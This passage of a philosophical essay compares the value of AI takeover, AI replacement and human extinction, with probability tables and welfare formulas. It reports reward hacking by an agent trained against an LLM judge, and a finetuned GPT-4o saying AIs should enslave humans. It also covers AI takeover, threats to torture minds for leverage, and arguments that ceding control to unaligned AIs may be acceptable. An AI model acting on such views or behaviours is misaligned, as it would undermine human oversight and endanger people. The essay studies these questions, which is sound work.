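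Soares's argument shows that something must cause an AI to have good values, but not that this cause is rare or hard to supply. One reader of his essay on the subject pointed out that even if cosmopolitan values don't arise automatically, it is difficult to rule out that they are fairly easy to produce.

### Soares's odds for aliens and AIs

In 2022 Soares gave odds in several scenarios for his seven bins, which run from Strong Utopia down to Strong Dystopia. He stressed that the odds were off the cuff. The table combines the two utopias and leaves out Strong Dystopia, to which he gave less than 0.5% in every scenario.

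| Who shapes the future | Either utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | Nearly 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Humans without superintelligence, if nobody else takes over | 82% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Humans without superintelligence, allowing for takeover by aliens | 18% | 21% | 15% | 42% | 3% |
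| Evolved aliens | About 5% | About 40% | About 30% | About 20% | About 5% |
| Misaligned AI | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Nearly 100% | Near 0% |

Most of the 82% in the second row is for Weak Utopia, with 14 percentage points for Strong Utopia. The third row is much worse because Soares expects humanity without superintelligence to lose control eventually. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens takes over, and a 20% chance that humans keep control.

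The figures for evolved aliens follow from that mixture, assuming misaligned AI nearly always leads to Unconscious Meh. For example, the chance of Pretty Good in the third row is about 21%. Humans who keep control contribute less than one percentage point (20% × 3%) and alien-built AI contributes almost nothing, so the other 20 points or so must come from evolved aliens. Dividing this by their 50% chance of taking over gives about a 40% chance of Pretty Good if they do.

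Soares ranks random aliens above misaligned AIs because aliens would have evolved, as we did. Natural selection favors organisms that leave descendants over many generations, and in social animals this can produce care for others as a side effect. Developers train AIs to be good at tasks that seem to need intelligence, and Soares expects the side effects of that training to have less in common with anything we value. He also thinks aliens are more likely than AIs to have passed through genetic and social bottlenecks like ours.

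He expects a similar difference in consciousness, which he sees as an accident of our evolutionary history that a mind could do without. On his main model, the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious are about 1 to 2 or 1 to 3. He is more pessimistic about AI, and thinks that if somebody produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% would be conscious.

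These odds involve a lot of guesswork. Humans are the only advanced species anyone has studied, and Soares says that his ranking of aliens above AIs could easily be wrong. Sharing more of our values could make the aliens worse, since a species that cares about suffering might want more of it. He expects both the very best and the very worst outcomes to come from conscious aliens, but thinks that shared values help on balance.

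### Christiano's good successors

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs could be good successors, but that not every AI would be. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must achieve at least 90% of the value that an aligned AI would. An AI could fall well short of this threshold and still create a quite valuable future.

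People who trust AIs to do something worthwhile often think of them as children, but Christiano finds corporations an equally realistic comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe doing some strange version of maximising profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any value. Companies may also learn to make AIs that seem lovable whatever the AIs want, and people who warned against handing control to the automated PepsiCo would then look like monsters.

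To show that some unaligned AIs could be good successors, Christiano describes a deliberately impractical way of making one. People would simulate the Earth, restarting as necessary, until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation. When its members were slightly less mature than we are, people would show them the real world and let them take over. Their goals would come from much the same process as ours, although nobody would have designed them to match.

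If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and still accept new ones, so the simulators would release only those that would do the same for others. If one in ten qualified, finding one would take about ten attempts, and the project would need roughly ten times the resources.

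A civilisation also has a selfish reason to take part. When it decides whether to release its simulated aliens, it may itself be simulated, with somebody watching to see what it does. Christiano uses this uncertainty to guide what humans should do, whereas Matolcsi's scheme uses it to influence an AI.

A critic replied that predicting whether an alien society would cooperate could be about as hard as aligning an AI. That is a serious objection to building anything this way, though Christiano already considers the method hopelessly intractable. The example is still useful if it persuades people that whether an AI would be a good successor is a different question from whether it is aligned.

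In the discussion that followed, a reader distinguished two kinds of good successor, and Christiano accepted the distinction. A directly good successor does things with our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good successor might not, but handing over to it is part of a policy that leads to good results elsewhere, because civilisations that follow the policy sometimes receive control in return. Christiano leaned slightly towards caring more about indirectly good successors. The simulated civilisation could be either kind. An automated PepsiCo would probably not be a good successor in either sense, because it would do little of value itself and nothing about its origin suggests that it would have handed over control if it had been in our position.

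Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them, though he said further thought could move this to zero or above 90%. He still regards good successors as a plan B, because an aligned AI would give people time to decide whether to hand over control, and they couldn't take control back from an unaligned one.

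### Experience without worthwhile goals, and the reverse

If an AI had rich conscious experiences but wanted only paperclips, it would be a moral patient, and torturing it would be wrong. Its civilisation may still contain hardly anything of value, because the AI would use nearly all its resources to make paperclips and would create experiences only when they helped. Christiano doubts that an AI with goals like this would produce a significant amount of good experience by accident, because nobody would be trying to produce any.

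A conscious AI that was indifferent to suffering could create bad experiences by accident. If the simplest way to build useful worker minds gave them something like pain, the AI would have no reason to avoid it. So if the AI can create other minds, its consciousness doesn't guarantee that the future is better than an empty one.

Suppose an AI has no experiences but wants a varied civilisation, full of art, science, strange customs and long friendships between machines that feel nothing. Someone who thinks only experience has value must call this future worthless, however interesting it looks. Soares isn't sure. He thinks humanity might on reflection prefer a universe with unconscious aliens to an empty one, especially if the aliens were fascinating to talk to. But he has also compared consciousness to the difference between an empty gallery and a gallery with someone in it to enjoy the art,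 which seems to count against a civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

The two AIs show that consciousness alone is a poor test of a successor. The paperclip-maker is conscious but leaves a nearly worthless future, while some cosmopolitans would be glad that the unfeeling civilisation existed even though the AI that built it is not conscious. An AI that is conscious and also wants others to have good lives avoids both problems, which is presumably why Faggella and Yudkowsky each ask for more than one quality.

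### Niceness towards agents with other values

A good cosmopolitan also has to decide how to treat AIs whose goals seem pointless. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI risk often reduce this to a contest over what to fill the universe with. Paperclip-makers want paperclips, utilitarians want as much pleasure as possible, and either would take people apart for materials if nothing else mattered to them. Nice people, by contrast, give some weight to what others want, so they wouldn't kill aliens just for using their resources badly.

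Carlsmith separates two fears about misaligned AI. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power and use it to make a future with almost no value. To isolate the second fear, he imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their own garages and gardens with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

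Suppose the paperclip-lovers are also smarter and harder-working than everybody else, and come to own nearly everything through honest trade. They still respect other people's rights, and everyone else has plenty of space to live as they please, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips. This is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded. Carlsmith considers it a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from mass murder.

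AIs can have a claim to tolerance even if the future they would create isn't good. That claim is weak for AIs that take over against their developers' intentions, because they have usually broken the rules that tolerance depends on. It matters more if AIs gain influence lawfully, or already live among us when people decide how to share out the future. Carlsmith thinks any plan to let all of humanity shape the future should plausibly include AIs that are moral patients, since excluding them merely for having different values would also justify excluding many humans.

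Carlsmith is unusually willing to extend this respect to AIs that may not be conscious. Aliens might have a concept slightly different from our "consciousness", decide that we lacked it, and treat us as objects. We would object, so it seems fair to be cautious when we judge AIs. But Carlsmith is talking about the ethics of cooperation, and a person could respect an unfeeling AI's property and still think it would be a disaster if such AIs filled the galaxies.

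Respecting others' boundaries doesn't settle who should get resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a deal in which current human values govern nearby space, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. It argues that although the result might look alien, human values will also change greatly over time, and the future might be far from ideal anyway. The deal is meant for AIs that are actually trying to do good. A cosmopolitan would have much less reason to accept it if an automated company controlled the distant regions.

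### How alien are the values of AI systems?

Soares bases his low opinion of AI values on training that rewards skill at tasks. But language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so they start from the work of an evolved species even though they did not evolve themselves. If that writing shapes their values, the models might be less alien than he expected.

Pressman has tried to estimate how likely AI successors are to have qualities we would value:

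| Quality | Pressman's probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There are separate AI minds that could care about one another | 90% |
| They care about one another, if they want to have fun | 99% |
| They get bored with repetition | 90% |
| They don't simply manipulate their own rewards | 80% |
| They keep learning and exploring | 90% |

Multiplying these estimates gives 46%, which Pressman lowers to about a third to account for what the list leaves out. He also gives a 50% chance that the successors would feel they had a will of their own, but doesn't think a good future requires this. Several of the estimates depend on what engineers will find useful. For instance, language models easily get stuck repeating themselves, so a working agent needs something that breaks the loop, and Pressman thinks boredom may be much the same thing.

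Pressman then multiplies the chances that each of the six qualities is missing and gets about one in 2.5 million for a future in which nothing of value remains. That is the chance that all six are missing at once, if they are independent. But a future can be worthless with only one missing. If value requires consciousness, for example, the chance of a worthless future is at least 20% by his own figures.

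Pressman uses a choice between two buttons to explain why a successor's qualities matter. One button carries a 15% chance of a disaster that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The other carries a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and build a future worth 70% of ours. He would press the second button, but not if the AIs would make only paperclips. Yet even if their future were worth nothing, the second button would carry the smaller chance of losing everything, 10% against 15%. He therefore needs another reason to reject it, such as the danger that paperclip-makers would also destroy alien civilisations as they expanded.

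The strongest evidence that AI minds are becoming more familiar concerns how they represent the world. Pressman points out that different large models learn features so similar that researchers can translate between some models' internal representations without matched examples. Researchers have also trained image classifiers whose mistakes make more sense to people. When an attacker alters a handwritten digit to fool one of these classifiers, the result tends to look like another digit, whereas meaningless noise would fool older systems.

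None of this shows that the models have good goals. An AI can understand kindness perfectly without caring about it. Pressman agrees that models with similar pictures of the world could pursue very different things, and his own experiments include an example. He trained an agent using another language model as the judge. Although the agent had learned from human text, it ended up writing "yes" over and over because this made the judge answer yes.

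Experiments from 2025 also found values that were recognisably human but not good. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice, in conversations unrelated to code. It did so in about 20% of answers to a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for wanting flawed code. The model seems to have picked up the character of a villain, which is common in human writing.

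Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' preferences were more consistent and more similar to one another. But GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others, which its developers presumably never intended. Such survey answers may not predict what a powerful AI would do, but they are evidence against the idea that models have no stable preferences.

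Values close to ours could also be worse than alien ones. One reader of Soares's odds gave misaligned AI a 60% chance of leading to Unconscious Meh, 10% to Conscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia, an outcome worse than an empty universe. The reader reasoned that developers train AIs on targets, such as predicting humans, that involve human concerns but aren't what we really want. An AI that pursued a distorted version of those concerns might fill the universe with minds and treat them badly, while an AI that cared only about paperclips would have less reason to create any minds.

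## Total utilitarian comparisons of extinction and takeover

Total utilitarians, unlike cosmopolitans, have to estimate how much an AI civilisation would be worth, because one spread over many galaxies might contain nearly all the welfare they would have to count.

### Astronomical waste

The standard totalist argument for reducing existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates how many people the unused energy of stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the region could hold 10²³ at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the people were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. The larger figure assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations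 a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ minds per star.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, settling them ten million years late loses 1% of their value, the same as an extra 1% chance of never settling them. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase today usually mean the loss from failing to expand, or from expanding badly, rather than from delay.

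This calculation compares a full future with an empty one. That is the right comparison for an asteroid but not for AI replacement, because the AIs would be using the stars. People who use Bostrom's numbers to show how important it is to prevent an AI takeover go wrong when they assume, without argument, that the AIs' civilisation would be worth nothing.

That assumption also affects how likely an empty future seems. Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) is an online debate about the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, including any AIs that matter morally. One questioner put literal extinction this century far below 1%, partly because they found it hard to imagine an AI disaster that leaves no AIs. The philosopher William MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for a catastrophe this century after which technologically capable life never evolves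 on Earth again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave about 90%, because he expects superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere and doubts that it would matter morally. A forecaster who agreed with Colbourn about what AIs would do, but thought they would matter morally, would have to give a much lower probability.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wrote *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* in 2024 partly as a reply to this use of Bostrom's argument. His case has four premises and a conclusion:

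1. Totalism is impartial between human and AI preferences.
2. Unaligned AIs may well be conscious.
3. Most humans are not total utilitarians, and many of their moral intuitions conflict with totalism.
4. If developers align AIs with human preferences, people will mostly use them for ordinary consumption.
5. It is therefore unclear whether a future with aligned AIs would contain more welfare than one with unaligned AIs, and alignment work may be roughly neutral on this view.

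The first premise is nearly true by definition. Hedonistic utilitarians count pleasant and unpleasant experience, and preference utilitarians count whether beings get what they want. Neither group cares whether the being is human. Changing an AI's goals to match ours gives us more of what we want, but the AI would satisfy some preferences even without the change.

Barnett supports the second premise with the example of the octopus. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may appear in most sophisticated minds. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. An AI with pointless goals could still be conscious, and might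 take real satisfaction in making a paperclip, as a person can in owning a luxury watch.

One commenter on the essay explained that many people are unmoved by this evidence because they think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and of consciousness, joy and curiosity as separate features that humans also happen to have. The octopus shows that evolution can produce consciousness more than once, but it is weaker evidence about machines, which developers train in a very different way.

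To support the third premise, Barnett points out that fewer people want children, and that our most common reason for creating other conscious beings is to eat them. People also want to preserve nature, even where data centres full of happy minds could be built. Most people are reluctant to raise birth rates by coercion, though a strict total utilitarian might recommend it. An AI without these preferences could create more welfare than we would.

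The fourth premise is Barnett's prediction that people with obedient AIs will spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether those AIs are conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers are more efficient, and the answer would probably be the same if the AIs worked for themselves.

Barnett puts the chance that alignment work is harmful on this view above 30%, and possibly above 40%. He still favours the work on the separate ground that it would help people alive today. But alignment work is "roughly neutral" for a total utilitarian only if human-led and AI-led futures have almost exactly the same expected value. Bostrom estimates that a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of an empty future is worth ten million years of delay. If a human-led future were better than an AI-led one by only one part in a million, a one-point cut in the risk of AI replacement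 would still be worth ten years of delay. If it were worse by that amount, the total utilitarian should want the takeover. Barnett's argument leaves open which future has the higher expected value.

Barnett's conclusion is also about a milder kind of AI than the word "takeover" suggests. He calls an AI unaligned if it doesn't share the preferences of its maker or user, much as employees don't share all of their employer's preferences but still cooperate and fit into society. An AI that has seized power against its developers' wishes has at least failed to learn the restraint they tried to teach it. That is some reason to expect its other values to be further from ours, so Barnett's argument may not apply to AIs that take over, even if it holds for ordinary unaligned ones.

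### Greenblatt's reply

In the discussion below the essay, Greenblatt objected that Barnett had focused on the wrong minds. He expects only a tiny fraction of computing power to go towards economic production, and little of that to matter morally. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could be worth far more than one designed to run a factory on the same hardware. Nearly all the value in the future would then come from agents who set out to create it, so a total utilitarian should ask whether humans or AIs would deliberately create more value.

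Greenblatt thinks humans could create a lot of good even if few of them cared about doing so. If people with 10% of all resources wanted to create as much good as possible while the rest competed for status, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars. Computing power makes a poor status symbol, so the first group could buy most of it cheaply. He also expects people to have a very long time to think about their values, with help from minds much cleverer than any today, and expects those who do so to tend to agree more than people do now.

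The market in his example would work equally well for AIs. If a few AIs wanted to create good lives and the others wanted trophies, the few could buy up the computing power too. The example is a good reason not to infer from today's household spending that distant galaxies will go to waste. But it favours humans only if they are more likely than AIs to include some who want to create good lives, and we already know that some humans do.

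Greenblatt's rough guess was that human control would achieve 5% to 20% of the value of a future run according to the values he would hold after long reflection, and that control by unaligned AIs would achieve 1% to 5%. Human control is four times better on the optimistic figures and five times better on the pessimistic ones, though the ranges meet at 5%. He also admitted that existing explanations of why human control is better for the long-term future are fairly weak, and called this "somewhat surprising and embarassing" (his spelling) given how many people work on AI risk for that reason.

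Barnett answered that AIs might be more eager than humans to create good lives. They learn from human writing, so they will probably have our moral concepts, and he guessed that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person. AIs might want large populations, whereas people seem to prefer small, rich ones. Engineers could also build AIs that get more welfare per gram of matter than we do. Another commenter reversed some of these arguments, saying that AIs might lack our utilitarian intuitions as well as our anti-utilitarian ones, and might care less about reproduction. Barnett thought the reversed arguments were weaker but didn't explain why. The commenter also said that we can't infer from the efficiency of AI minds whether AIs would want to create happy ones.

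Barnett was even more doubtful about reflection. He doesn't believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, and sees no reason why different people who reflected for a long time would come to agree. Greenblatt is willing to leave the future to later generations of humans, whose values will differ from his, so Barnett asked why he wouldn't leave it to AIs. Greenblatt answered that he loses some value with other humans too, but less than he would with AIs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be as happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future as to give it to human children.

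Like Christiano, other commenters argued that alignment is worth having even if the two futures look equally good today, because people who keep control can still choose to hand it over later. Barnett thought this "option value" argument privileged human judgement arbitrarily, since the people using the option will be a new generation with its own values. Greenblatt agreed that the option is valuable only if the people who hold it will choose well. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises a similar problem for the option value of preventing extinction. Most future harm would probably come from indifferent or malicious agents, who are the least likely to use the option to put things right.

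The exchange did not settle how much of its resources each civilisation would deliberately spend on good lives, or whether human reflection is more likely than AI reflection to reach conclusions that a total utilitarian would welcome. Greenblatt is more convincing about where most of the value would come from. His case about who would create it rests on the few humans who already care about such things and on the hope that others will come to care too. He also challenged Barnett to explain why, if both humans and unaligned AIs would waste most of the future, we should settle for either instead of campaigning for humanity to hand over most resources to an AI successor with carefully chosen values.

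### A formula for comparing futures

The dispute is easier to follow with three factors. Let *r* be the share of reachable resources that a civilisation uses, *a* the share of those that it deliberately devotes to creating value, and *v* the value it gets from each unit, as a fraction of what the best possible use would give. The share of the achievable value that it realises is then

V = *r* × *a* × *v*

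In the invented example below, a mediocre human future uses half the reachable resources and AI replacement uses 90%.

| Future | *r* | *a* | *v* | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre human future | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% |
| AI replacement, if AIs devote little to value | 90% | 5% | 40% | 1.8% |
| AI replacement, if AIs devote half to value | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |

The two versions of AI replacement differ only in *a*, the share of resources devoted to creating value, and that difference reverses the ranking of AIs and humans. The AIs create more value than the humans if they devote more than about 28% of their resources to doing so, even though they are half as good at it.

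Barnett would say that the formula leaves something out, because resources that nobody devotes to creating value can still produce some. A total utilitarian has no reason to ignore happiness because its owner was being selfish. If *b* is the average value of a unit spent on anything else, the formula becomes

V = *r* × (*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *b*)

If *b* is 20% in both futures, the mediocre human future realises 17.5% of the achievable value, and AI replacement realises 18.9% even when the AIs devote only 5% to creating value. AI replacement realises more because the AIs use more of the universe, but only if *b*, the value of ordinary consumption relative to the best possible use, is above about 17%. In a comment on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the post that introduced the online debate, Zach Stein-Perlman says the best possible use is "wildly better" than anything that arises without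 deliberate effort. If he is right, *b* is close to zero and the comparison depends on Greenblatt's question about who would aim at value.

On any version of the formula, a takeover that preserves humans scores almost the same as one in which AIs replace them, if the AIs do the same things with the rest of space. Eight billion people on Earth are less than a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ that Bostrom thought one supercluster could hold. A total utilitarian would care about the difference mainly as a clue to the AIs' values, since AIs that spare people might treat other minds well too.

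The formula also assumes that twice the resources can produce twice the value. MacAskill considers this the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He imagines a large, peaceful and very happy population that stays in the solar system for five billion years. People could affect about 10²² stars, so on a linear view this society achieves about one part in 10²² of the possible value. On the same view, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large would be better, because the expected size is twice as great. MacAskill finds that hard to accept, though he thinks views on which extra people add less and less value also have serious problems. If value does level off, a comfortable human future could be close to the best one, and an AI civilisation would gain little by being bigger.

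### If others would settle the same space

If humans went extinct, aliens might eventually use the resources we left behind, in which case extinction would lose less value than Bostrom's argument suggests. He mentioned in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will have settled parts of it before we arrive.

*Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* (Maxime Riché, 2025) estimates how much of humanity's potential share other civilizations would take if humanity never spread through space. The best guess is 84%, and a more conservative model gives 64%. If those civilizations would create as much value per star as we would, our extinction would lose only the remaining 16% of the value, or 36% on the conservative estimate. An AI that took our whole share, kept other civilizations out and made nothing of value would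 lose 100%. By this measure, the takeover is about six times as bad as extinction, or nearly three times on the conservative estimate.

More generally, suppose others would take a share *s* of the resources and get *q* times as much value from each unit as humans would. An AI civilisation that keeps them out is worse than an empty world if its value, as a fraction of the human civilisation's, is below

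*s* × *q*

If *s* is 84% and aliens are half as good as humans, AIs would have to achieve 42% of what humans would for takeover to be as good as extinction. The midpoints of Greenblatt's guesses about human and AI control imply that AIs would achieve roughly a quarter, so on those numbers extinction is better than takeover.

Riché's estimate of *s* depends on an unusual argument for giving extra weight to the possibility that civilisations are common. A very large universe may contain many exact copies of us, and if civilisations are common, there would be more copies making the same choice as us. Evidential decision theory supports the extra weight because it treats our choice as evidence of what our copies choose. Causal decision theory counts only what our own choice brings about, and on that theory most of the resources would probably stay unused. Riché replies that someone unsure which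 theory is right should still act largely on the evidential one, because much more is at stake if it is correct.

Other evidence suggests a emptier universe. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg summarises work with two colleagues on why we see no aliens. They replaced single guesses about how often life and intelligence arise with the full range of uncertainty, and found a large probability that there is little or no alien life. But Earth might produce another civilisation if humans died out and other life survived. Riché notes that the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in the symposium that human-like technological culture may be an unusual product of evolution, unlikely to arise again in other animals.

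The comparison also applies only to AIs that expand into space. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* thought many AI catastrophes would leave room for alien civilisations. If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, or never left the solar system, the aliens would find our share of space unoccupied. Aliens could also lose control of their own AIs, in which case *q* might be no higher than the value of an AI takeover here.

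Greenblatt has published a ranking that brings these cases together, in a comment on Tremlett's post from March 2025. He called it his current overall guess. From best to worst, it runs:

1. A fairly enlightened human society that shares his moral outlook is in control, and power is widely distributed.
2. Humans are in control, and power is about as democratic as it is now.
3. A human dictator is in control.
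4. Humans die out but other primates survive, and probably develop a civilisation within 10 to 100 million years.
5. All life on Earth dies out, but there may be aliens.
6. Misaligned AIs take over.
7. All life on Earth dies out and there are no aliens, so nobody ever uses the resources.
8. The future contains suffering on a vast scale.

Greenblatt considers an AI takeover worse than the destruction of all life on Earth if aliens might later settle our region of space, and better if they won't. He puts the chance that aliens, or AIs built by aliens, could settle most of the region at about 50%, and expects aliens to share his values much more than misaligned AIs would. He ranks takeover above the region staying empty forever because the AIs' civilisation might have some value, and because trade with other civilisations, including acausal trade, could lead the AIs to use some of their resources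 for good.

The order reflects only the very long-term future. It ranks a pandemic that kills everyone as better than a takeover in which everyone survives in comfort, though few people would choose the pandemic for themselves. Someone more confident than Greenblatt that the universe is empty would have to rank takeover higher. A human dictator ranks above every form of human extinction, so on this view a takeover by disobedient AIs is worse than a tyrant controlling obedient ones.

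### Futures worse than an empty world

Soares's scale had two bins for futures worse than nothing, and a total utilitarian needs them because suffering counts as negative welfare. Stein-Perlman quotes a way of extending the sum. "Hedonium" is computing hardware arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and "dolorium" is hardware arranged to produce as much pain. If a civilisation spends energy on both, its net value for a hedonistic utilitarian is approximately

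(energy spent on hedonium × pleasure per unit) − (energy spent on dolorium × pain per unit)

Ordinary life on planets is too small to affect the total. An AI civilisation could therefore use every star, contain trillions of happy citizens, and still be worse than an empty universe because of what it did with a small part of its hardware.

Suffering is more likely to come from work than from dolorium, which hardly anyone would want for its own sake. A large AI system might contain many smaller processes, some of which could have experiences of their own. Those that suffer are called suffering subroutines. One commenter on Barnett's essay expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than consuming them, and worried about what that work would feel like. Fear and stress could be useful to an AI civilisation that was indifferent to suffering. Pain may be too crude to motivate a clever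 mind, and people pursuing difficult goals mostly try to avoid it.

Humans might be just as indifferent. Although few people want animals to suffer, factory farming causes enormous suffering because people want cheap meat. If the cheapest digital workers were unhappy, a human civilisation with obedient AIs could create far more of them than there are farm animals today. Alignment would ensure that the AIs did what people asked, but that wouldn't help the workers if people didn't ask whether they were suffering. A mediocre human future could therefore be worse than an empty universe, even if all the humans in it were content.

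An AI that wanted something from a civilisation that cares about welfare might threaten to create minds and torture them. Most such threats might never be carried out, because doing so uses up resources and gains nothing directly, but an agent might sometimes follow through to show that it is serious. The danger would be greatest if the AI understood exactly what others care about.

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. The table shows how the ranking of the five example futures changes when suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. The amounts of happiness and suffering are invented, but weighting them equally gives the values used earlier, from 100 for the near-best future to 0 for the two without people.

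| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value with equal weights | Value if suffering counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 101 | 1 | 100 | 91 |
| Mediocre human future | 13 | 3 | 10 | −17 |
| Preserved humans | 2 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| AI replacement | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empty world rises from joint last to second, and the mediocre human future falls from second to last because it contains the most suffering. This order depends on how much suffering each future contains. The mediocre future might stay near the top if its people took good care of their digital workers. On the most extreme view, which gives no weight to happiness, no future can rank above the empty world.

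Even then, extinction might not reduce suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that human extinction would be bad if wild animals live mostly miserable lives and only humans could ever change that. The effect on suffering also depends on whether other life from Earth, aliens or AIs would replace us. If aliens settled space in our place, they might treat their digital workers worse than we would have treated ours.

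## Human-centred reasons against extinction and takeover

People who fear extinction or an AI takeover may fear for people now alive, want humankind to continue, favour their own species, or object to anyone seizing control of the world without consent. Few are thinking about total welfare in distant galaxies. Someone can hold all four human-centred reasons, but each gives a different ranking of the five example futures.

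### Harm to people now alive

On person-affecting views, the number of deaths matters far more than the long future. The empty world and AI replacement are therefore the worst of the five futures, and equally bad, because everyone now alive dies in both. What the AIs later do in space does not change this ranking. The preserved humans future is far better, and could even rank above the mediocre human future if the AIs supply better medicine than people would have developed.

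The same reasoning can favour building advanced AI quickly. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that AI could make people much richer and extend their lives, so delay would deprive people now alive of large benefits. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone would die. But without radical life extension, billions of people will die over the next several decades anyway, and he doesn't think extinction would be far worse than that. He guesses that delay is bad for people now alive if AI has less than a one in three chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. A brief pause could still help them if it made AI much safer, though he doubts it would.

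Barnett compares the gamble to driving, which most people do even though the lifetime risk of dying in a car is above 1%. But drivers choose that risk for themselves, and a fatal crash leaves nearly everyone else alive. He has a better answer to the objection that life extension is speculative. He argues that extinction by AI is speculative too, and that both predictions assume AI will become extremely powerful. But AI might help somebody make a deadly pathogen years before it could cure ageing.

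### Wealth, longer lives and acceptable risk

Barnett's threshold comes from an economic model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones made up the 1% for illustration.) A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by the value that economists put on small reductions in the risk of death. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Let *v* be that ratio, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk of extinction. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

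*δ* × *v* < *g*

At the start, the left side is 6% and the right side is 10%, so the AI should run. As people get richer, money matters less to them and life matters more, so *v* rises. The AI should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, which takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction over those years is 33%, which is the source of the "one in three". Economists measure how quickly the value falls with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for log utility and higher when the value falls faster. If *γ* is 2, people should stop running the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If *γ* is 3, the acceptable total risk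 is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12% and nobody should run the AI.

In a second version, the whole risk comes when people first use the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking when the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Value of extra money | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy | AI brings unlimited consumption, but no longer lives |
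|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (*γ* = 1.01, almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| Falls faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| Falls faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can increase welfare only up to a limit. Longer lives raise the justifiable risk much more, since people are then trading one risk of death against another. Barnett's one-in-three risk is therefore justified only if utility is close to logarithmic or AI lengthens lives considerably.

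The hypothetical forecaster who puts extinction at 10% should refuse the gamble in the middle row if AI brings only wealth, but accept it if AI also doubles life expectancy. Using the forecaster's 20% for takeover instead would be a mistake, because the risk in the model is that everyone dies.

Jones's calculation gives some weight to people not yet born, so it isn't strictly person-affecting. But the results would be the same if nobody else were born and people now alive discounted their own future by 1% a year. Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and *γ* at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length. If life expectancy doubles, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

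### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

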